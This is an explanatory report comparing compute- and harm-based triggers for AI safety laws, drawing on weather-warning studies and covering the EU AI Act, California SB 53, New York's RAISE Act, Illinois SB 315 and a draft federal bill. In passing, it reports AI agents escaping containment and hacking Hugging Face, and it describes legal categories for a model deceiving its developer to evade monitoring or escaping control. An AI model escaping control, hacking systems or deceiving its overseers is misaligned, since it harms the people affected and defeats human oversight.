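# Impact-based versus criteria-based triggers for AI safety obligations

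## What is a trigger for a safety duty, and what are the two kinds?

AI safety rules put duties on the companies that build AI models. These may include testing a model before release, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a government. Few rules put every duty on every developer, so each duty needs a trigger, which is the condition that brings it into force. A criteria-based trigger uses a measurable property of the model or its developer, such as the amount of computation used in training, a test score or the company's revenue. An impact-based trigger uses the expected harm, given the system, its users and the people it could affect. Weather services face the same choice for their warnings, and many have switched from one kind of trigger to the other, so researchers could study what changed. A later section covers how far those results apply to companies under a legal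 duty.

### One model, two answers

A release from November 2026 shows how the two kinds of trigger can give different results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification program.

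Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations), a measure of training compute that counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model and therefore one compute figure, so they fall on the same side of the threshold. It is hard for outsiders to tell which side, since labs usually keep these figures secret. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but that doesn't establish whether this one did.

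A rule about expected harm needs other facts. Expected harm is the sum, over the ways harm could occur, of probability times size:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

One term in the sum might cover a criminal gang that uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and another a thief who gets hold of a vetted customer's login. Nearly every probability in the sum depends on the release condition, which is whether the developer makes the model available internally, to vetted customers, to the public, or as downloadable weights (the files that let anyone run the model on their own machines). Fable has a very large number of possible attackers, but its safeguards limit what they can do with it. Few people have access to Mythos, but they can use more of what it can do. The two sums will almost certainly differ, and working out which is larger takes careful analysis. Anthropic reasoned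 in much this way about an earlier pair, released in June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company wrote that people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, so it released a guarded version to the public and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a version with some of the safeguards lifted.

A criteria-based trigger can use properties other than compute. Many developers' own safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A trigger could also use pretraining loss (also expressed as "perplexity"), which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement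 learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Fable and Mythos would therefore share a loss figure too. Test scores are more complicated to use because a model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous ability. A rule that uses scores therefore has to specify whether testers get the version with safeguards or the version without.

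### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study disasters split expected damage into parts. Kaltenberger, Schaffhauser and Staudinger (2020), in *What the weather will do*, give the usual formula:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

The hazard is the dangerous thing or event. Exposure is who and what it can reach, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Because the formula multiplies the three, a severe hazard that reaches nobody produces no risk.

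Suppose forecasters see an even chance that 50 millimetres of rain will fall in a day on each of two places. One is flat farmland with 20 houses, where that much rain would flood 1 house in 20. The other is a steep town with 2,000 houses, where water would run off roofs and paving into the lower streets and flood 1 house in 5. The expected number of flooded houses is 0.5 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.5 on the farmland and 0.5 × 2,000 × 0.2 = 200 in the town. A warning based on 50 millimetres of rain treats the two places alike, while one based on flooded houses might go only to the town. The contrast can be as sharp within one city. The United Nations University explainer *What Is Impact-Based Early Warning and Why Does It Matter?* compares a well-protected neighbourhood with an informal settlement that has poor drainage and no safe way out.

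The three factors are related. Kaltenberger and colleagues note that the local climate is involved in all of them, since how often a hazard returns is related to how vulnerable a place is, and building codes and land-use zoning affect vulnerability in turn. A town that gets heavy rain every autumn has usually built drains for it, so the same rain can do far more damage in a town that gets it once in fifty years.

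In AI, the hazard is a dangerous ability or behaviour, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Exposure covers the people who can use the model and the systems that they or the model can reach. Vulnerability is the state of those systems, for instance whether a hospital has installed its security updates and keeps backups. Vetting customers mainly reduces exposure. Safeguards reduce the hazard that a given user can draw on. Patching software reduces vulnerability, which the developer mostly can't control.

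However, people can be exposed to a model's risks before it is released. In 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An impact-based trigger that covered only a model's customers would have left out the people affected by this incident.

### Misses, false alarms and proxies

A trigger can fail by not firing when harm occurs (a miss) or by firing when no harm occurs (a false alarm).

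Whether an incident must be reported depends as much on the law's trigger as on the incident itself. California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed this gap to reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. The same incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*).

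The safeguards on Fable 5 give a smaller-scale example of false alarms. They act on single requests, sending queries on certain topics to a less capable model. Anthropic tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers, so it is only an upper bound on the share of sessions with false alarms.

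Both errors occur because a trigger almost always measures a proxy for harm, something easier to observe that tends to go along with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes two weaknesses that all thresholds share. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold cuts the scale at one point. A threshold also has to use what people can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the risk.

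Under any proxy, some dangerous models score low and some harmless ones score high. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more of both, and raising it catches fewer. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, and McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation. The lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but would also put duties on some harmless ones. A better proxy can reduce both errors because it separates the two groups more cleanly, but as long as they overlap, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

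Impact-based triggers have this problem too, because estimates of harm are uncertain and someone still has to decide how much expected harm is enough to impose a duty. Suppose a duty costs C and would prevent a loss L if the harm was coming, and let p be the probability that it was. The duty is worth imposing when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If the duty costs $1 million and the loss would be $1 billion, the trigger should fire at a probability of one in a thousand. Of the cases right at that threshold, 999 in 1,000 will be false alarms, even though the threshold is correct. So a long run of false alarms does not by itself show that a trigger for very large harms is badly set, though it may exhaust the patience of those who bear the cost. False alarms are also hard to count when a duty works, since harm that a safeguard prevented looks from outside just like harm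 that was never coming.

### What sets a warning off, what it says, and what people must do

Discussions of weather warnings often conflate the condition that triggers a warning with the warning's text and the response it calls for. UNU, for example, contrasts a standard warning, "50 millimetres of rainfall expected", with one that tells readers to expect flooding in low-lying neighbourhoods and impassable roads. These differ only in their text, because a weather service could send the second message automatically every time the forecast passed 50 millimetres.

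Kaltenberger and colleagues propose separate terms for a warning's text and the criteria for issuing it. They call a warning "impact-oriented" if its text describes the likely damage in terms people can picture and gives clear advice on what to do, and they use "impact-based" for the criteria. They state that the form of the text is independent of the criteria, so an impact-oriented warning may be issued when a plain threshold is crossed. Other writers use "impact-based warning" for either, so readers need to check whether a study changed the trigger or only the wording.

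Their survey, which ran from August 2018 to May 2019 and drew answers from 32 of 37 European weather services, suggests that the mixture was common. On their own websites, 41% of the services issued impact-oriented warnings, and another 28% did so for some hazards. Yet 66% decided on warnings using climatology-based thresholds, which depend on how unusual a value is for the place, and 31% used fixed ones. A climatology-based threshold is still a criteria-based trigger, though rarity serves as a rough proxy for vulnerability. At least a third of the services must therefore have used both climatology-based thresholds and impact-oriented texts, though not necessarily in the same warnings. Few had the means to do much more. 69% ran no impact models for their warnings, and when asked how they assessed impact-based criteria, 94% named forecasters' experience. Kaltenberger and colleagues recommend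 the mixture as a low-cost way to start, with generic texts on impacts, climatology-based thresholds and daily calls with civil protection authorities about what damage to expect.

The response is also a separate matter. Protective action is whatever the recipient of a warning does to reduce harm, such as moving a car to higher ground, and the body that issues the warning may not decide what to advise. In the survey, 72% of services worked with civil protection authorities or took their expert advice on what to tell people to do, and 34% thought that even describing the likely damage was another authority's job.

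AI rules allow the same combinations. A law can apply at a certain amount of training compute and require the developer to assess the risk of catastrophe. The duty concerns impact, but the trigger is criteria-based, so the developer doesn't have to assess a model below the threshold, however dangerous it is. Conversely, a rule could be triggered by expected harm and require the developer only to publish test scores.

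### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues offer the clearest classification of thresholds for AI. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which those who exceed a set value of some quantity receive more scrutiny. They sort thresholds by the quantity used and match each kind with a rule from another field.

| Level | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the value is known |
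|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplaces with at most 10 employees are exempt from keeping some injury logs | At any time |
| Cost | Training compute | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development |
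| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After deployment |

The report advises policymakers to choose the kind of threshold that fits the rule's purpose. It gives the least support to developer-level thresholds, because small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. A rule based on headcount could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

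In the last row, Bommasani and colleagues use "impact" to mean reach, or how many people or businesses use a model. They add that the type of use also matters, and mention employment, housing, health and criminal justice, where a model's output can change the course of someone's life. This brings in some of what is at stake, but the definition includes neither the probability nor the size of harm. In the terms set out above, a count of users is a criteria-based trigger that captures part of exposure. It would cover a chatbot that writes birthday poems for 50 million people but miss a model with no safeguards and forty users, all skilled at breaking into power grids. The test of finding software flaws does capture a hazard, but it is in a different row, and no row multiplies hazard by exposure.

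This reading of "impact" also explains the timing in the table. A model's users can be counted only after its release, so a user threshold comes too late for duties about how to train the model or whether to release it. An estimate of expected harm can come earlier, and the report acknowledges that developers can sometimes prepare estimates in advance. But such an estimate would do worse on the report's other two tests: whether people agree on how to measure a quantity and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checking matters most where the developer holds the facts. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, and "widespread null compliance" followed.

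## Which triggers do AI laws and bills use now?

As of December 2026, nearly all laws on the most capable AI models use training compute to determine which developers they cover. Laws on matters such as hiring and credit apply based on what people use a system for. Expected harm seldom determines whom a law covers. It tends to matter later, when a covered company has to work out what to assess and report.

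| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What switches it on | Main duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, reports of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | Use in a listed field, or as a safety component of a regulated product | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight |
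| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit |
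| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Use in a sensitive field, or training compute | Risk management and user protection for sensitive uses; safety measures for large models |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Draft, in circulation since October 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP; a separate harm test for blocking | Outside evaluation; a judge can stop a release |

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

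The EU AI Act treats training compute as evidence of capability. Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The Act defines these capabilities by reference to the most advanced models (Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*), so the standard rises as the best models improve. Regulators would struggle to test every model against a moving standard, and Article 51 gives them a shortcut by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP (text reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX).

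According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The Act's preamble, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers usually know well ahead because they have to reserve computing resources before training starts. The developer can argue with its notice that the model doesn't belong in the class. Suppose a company plans a cheap chatbot that will take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and expects it to trail the best models by two years. The company has to notify the Commission while the chatbot is still in training, and it can send evidence that the finished model will fall well short of the frontier. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands.

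The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include how many businesses and individuals use the model, how far it can act on its own and which tools it can access. User numbers measure exposure, while autonomy and tools are relevant to hazard, so designation is closer to an impact-based trigger than the presumption is. But it still doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability or size of the harm. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a model that it has designated.

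Rebuttal probably corrects false alarms more reliably than designation corrects misses. A developer who believes its model is harmless has the relevant facts, wants to avoid the duties and is already in contact with the Commission. The Commission can designate a small but dangerous model only if it or its panel notices the model, which nobody had a duty to report.

Developers of models in the class must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI), and test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

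### Rules that follow the use

The AI Act has a different trigger for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. A system counts as high-risk, regardless of training compute, if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives toys, medical devices and vehicles as examples of the products, and recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition as examples of the listed uses. The high-risk rules therefore apply when a bank uses a language model to score loan applicants, but not when it uses the same model to write its newsletter.

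A list of uses takes account of context but only roughly approximates expected harm, because legislators judged the danger once for a whole class of uses. Software that ranks applicants for 12 jobs a year at a bakery falls under the same heading as software that ranks 2 million applicants for a multinational. Article 6(3) of the Act partly addresses this by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

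The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. One reason was that the technical standards describing how to comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated that month. An earlier version of the amendments tied the start of the duties to the standards, but legislators replaced that link with fixed dates, so the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are ready.

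Colorado's SB 26-189, a 2026 statute on automated decisions, also applies based on how people use a system. The Center for Data Innovation groups it with California's rules on automated decisions and with amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act. These rules cover harms such as discrimination and misuse of data, which the laws on the most capable models mostly don't cover.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses both approaches. It has a category of "high-impact" AI for systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. A separate article puts safety duties on the developers of systems above a compute threshold, which a government decree set at 10^26 FLOP. A small model that helps a hospital with diagnosis can therefore fall under only the high-impact duties, while a far larger chatbot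 can fall under only the compute-based ones.

### California's compute line and the two states that copied it

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the model exists.

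The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its first stage of training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold although neither stage is alone. The wording is less clear about a company that downloads somebody else's over-threshold model and adjusts it slightly. The definition of a model includes the original training run, which would put the adjusted version over the threshold, but the definition of a developer refers to compute that the developer itself has used.

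All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train the largest model in the world without taking on these extra duties.

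The legislature knew that this would leave gaps. In the law's findings, it said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. The crude trigger is easier to defend because the duties are fairly light. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the aim of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Posting a model's release date and intended uses costs almost nothing, and under the C/L rule in the previous section, a duty that costs little is worth imposing even when the probability of harm is very small.

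Compute and revenue determine which developers the law covers, but each large developer sets a further trigger in its own safety framework. It must define capability thresholds for recognising models that could cause a catastrophe, and describe how it applies safeguards when its assessments call for them. The law also requires the developer to comply with its framework, so thresholds that began as voluntary policy become binding.

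New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment also removed a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and the coverage of distilled models, which developers make by training a small model to imitate a larger one, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The duties now closely follow California's, but developers must report incidents sooner. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that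 an incident has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the same compute and revenue tests. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement covering matters such as ownership and contacts. The audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Revenue matters especially in Illinois because the section on civil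 penalties for breaches such as an unreported incident names only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but that section sets no fine if they don't.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Companies benefit from having one set of definitions to follow, but the laws also have the same gaps. None of them covers a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it is. Fixing this is slower than in the EU because SB 53 doesn't let any California agency change the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this, and both considerations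 favour compute thresholds.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Once the state laws have selected a company, most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all three define by harm. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

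- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. In Illinois, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

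This harm test differs from a test of expected harm, in which many small losses can outweigh one large one. The statutory definition excludes every incident below a fixed size and gives no figure for probability. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $200,000 from each of 10,000 small businesses. The total loss is $2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, all of them fall far below the minimum size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a single $1.5 billion attack has an expected cost of only $1.5 million, yet it would qualify if a court considered that chance material.

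SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents that involve their smaller models, but it does not require them to.

The harm requirement also narrows what developers of larger models must report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

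If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and did $10 million in damage without hurting anyone, California's law would require its developer to report the incident only if the agent's conduct fit the law's description of deception. This would be true however much compute was used to train the agent. Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the law's 10^26 compute threshold for the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models, but a break-in like the $10 million example would still fall outside most of the law's definition of a reportable incident.

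### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill in which compute and harm trigger different steps. Politico obtained the confidential text in October 2026, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it. The bill would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. If evaluators found a potential catastrophe, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal department or agency could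 suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The state laws use the same figures, but California uses them to define the risks that a company must study and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit the government's power to stop a release. The draft's reported list of dangers is also shorter than California's, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as murder that a model commits without human supervision.

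TechSpot's reporter objected that a model able to kill 49 people and do $999 million in damage would escape. Every threshold creates cases like that, and estimates of harm from an unreleased model are far too rough to tell 49 deaths from 51. Who bears the burden of proof will probably affect more cases. In the EU, a model above the compute line stays in the stricter class unless its developer can show that it doesn't belong there. Under the draft, a model above the line can go on sale unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. Much of the government's evidence would come from evaluators whom the lab may pay, as long as the payment doesn't affect their independence. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of an eight-week assessment could wait until the eighth week to report it.

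There is good reason to demand more evidence for blocking a model than for making its developer publish a report. Suppose that blocking a release costs a developer and its customers $500 million. By the C/L rule, blocking is worthwhile to prevent a $1 billion loss only if the loss is more likely than not, but for a $20 billion loss, a probability above 1 in 40 is enough. Even with a fixed minimum of $1 billion, the judge would therefore still have to decide how likely the harm must be.

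David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, objected to the compute line. He wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed compute line does tend to cover more models every year, which supports the direction of his prediction. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and a line at 10^25 would cover even more.

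How much this would hurt start-ups depends largely on whether the bill has a revenue test like California's. Before Sacks posted, an Anthropic spokesperson had defended the draft in general terms, telling Politico that it contained "sensible policies" the company had been advocating since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Anthropic's June recommendation proposed the 10^25 line for large developers, and a bill limited to them would spare most start-ups. Without that limit, a start-up above the line would have to undergo evaluations even if its models were far from meeting the harm test.

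The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, uses the states' higher figure of 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The center would prefer no permanent figure and wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly.

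## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

Most of these laws use training compute because developers can work it out early and at little cost. But compute is only indirectly related to danger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both patterns have exceptions, which have become more common since lawmakers set the thresholds.

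### How to count it

A language model contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model reads text. The text arrives in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. That takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

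training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, but California's law would not cover it. A model with 2 trillion parameters would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

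Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design rather than a dense one. Each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, and only those count toward training compute. If the model with 2 trillion parameters used 100 billion of them per token, its training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip working at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The two methods should roughly agree, so regulators can compare them to check a developer's figure.

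Deciding which computation to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first stage of training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured only that stage, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be impractical. They also considered the omission small, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Even an extra 14% matters only for a model already near the threshold, such as one pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

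The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts, including Heim, that recommends a broader count. It would include all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, but allow specific exclusions. The study does not represent the Commission's opinion. The AI Act's preamble also favours a broad count and mentions synthetic data (training text that other models write) and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, citing the arrival of models trained specifically to reason.

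Reasoning training has made it much more important to decide which compute to count. In a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI warned that reasoning training could soon take up most of the total. A count limited to pre-training would then leave out most of the compute.

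### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models regulators should look at. A developer can estimate it before training starts and know it before release, so duties can begin before anyone is exposed to the finished model. Compute is also a single number that takes little work to calculate, and companies that rent out chips could confirm the figure without learning how the model works.

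A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, which is usually less dangerous. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small firms without having to define them.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute tracks risk. Larger training runs predictably make a model better at predicting text, and better prediction tends to go with greater ability. Greater ability increases risk because people can misuse the model for more things and will rely on it more. The relationship weakens at each step. They describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and a still cruder one for large-scale harm.

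For that reason, they want to use compute as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They would also allow a law to require precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. California's law largely fits this design because it combines a compute threshold with capability thresholds that companies set themselves.

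A filter for dangerous models should be judged mainly by the ones it misses, because they may never undergo the tests that might have revealed the danger. Flagging a harmless model only means that someone pays for tests that find nothing.

### Forecasts of how many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have crossed 10^26. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. The ranges are wide because small changes in the growth rate compound over several years.

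Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is broadly consistent with this. The projection allows for uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. Epoch expects to undercount models above a threshold once the largest models far exceed it, because developers document smaller models less often and fewer of them meet its standard for notability. It concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold.

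Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 gives a reason to lower these forecasts. IT之家 reported that the company's Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in a forum thread in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had estimated from chip prices and running costs that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of initial training. After the disclosure, he reworked the estimate on the assumption that the real figure was four times lower. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' models by as much, fewer models have crossed 10^26 FLOP than the forecasts assume.

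These figures don't directly measure false alarms, because nobody knows how many of the covered models could cause serious harm. They do show that a fixed compute threshold will cover many models well behind the best, and false alarms are most likely among those models. The burden on companies grows more slowly than the number of covered models, because a company that releases five in a year can use the same safety framework and testing team for all of them.

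A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would avoid most of this growth. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but advise against using it to track a particular level of ability over time.

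### Frontier models under 10^26

The clearest evidence that compute thresholds miss models they should catch is Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many used considerably less than that amount. According to a clarification that backslashN cites, the figures include reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so its omission does not explain the low totals.

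The disclosure does not identify the models, and Nesov points out that "most" could still leave the largest, Fable and Mythos, above the line. If even one Claude model is above it, California's law covers Anthropic as a company. A developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 would have no duties under that law, even if one of them were the most capable in the world.

McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures. If so, two companies could build equally capable models, one with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 1.5 × 10^26, and only the less efficient company would have to comply.

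However, the disclosure is stronger evidence against the 10^26 threshold than against using compute in general. A model can fall below 10^26 and still be among the 20 largest training runs of its year, in which case a threshold that moved with the frontier would cover it. Compute would fail as a filter if highly capable models regularly came from runs far smaller than the largest. Anthropic's belief about its own efficiency suggests that this may be happening, but no one can tell unless the rest of the industry publishes its figures.

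### How a fixed line ages

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. Its method places models and tests on one scale to compare models that had no tests in common and track how much compute each level of ability required over time.

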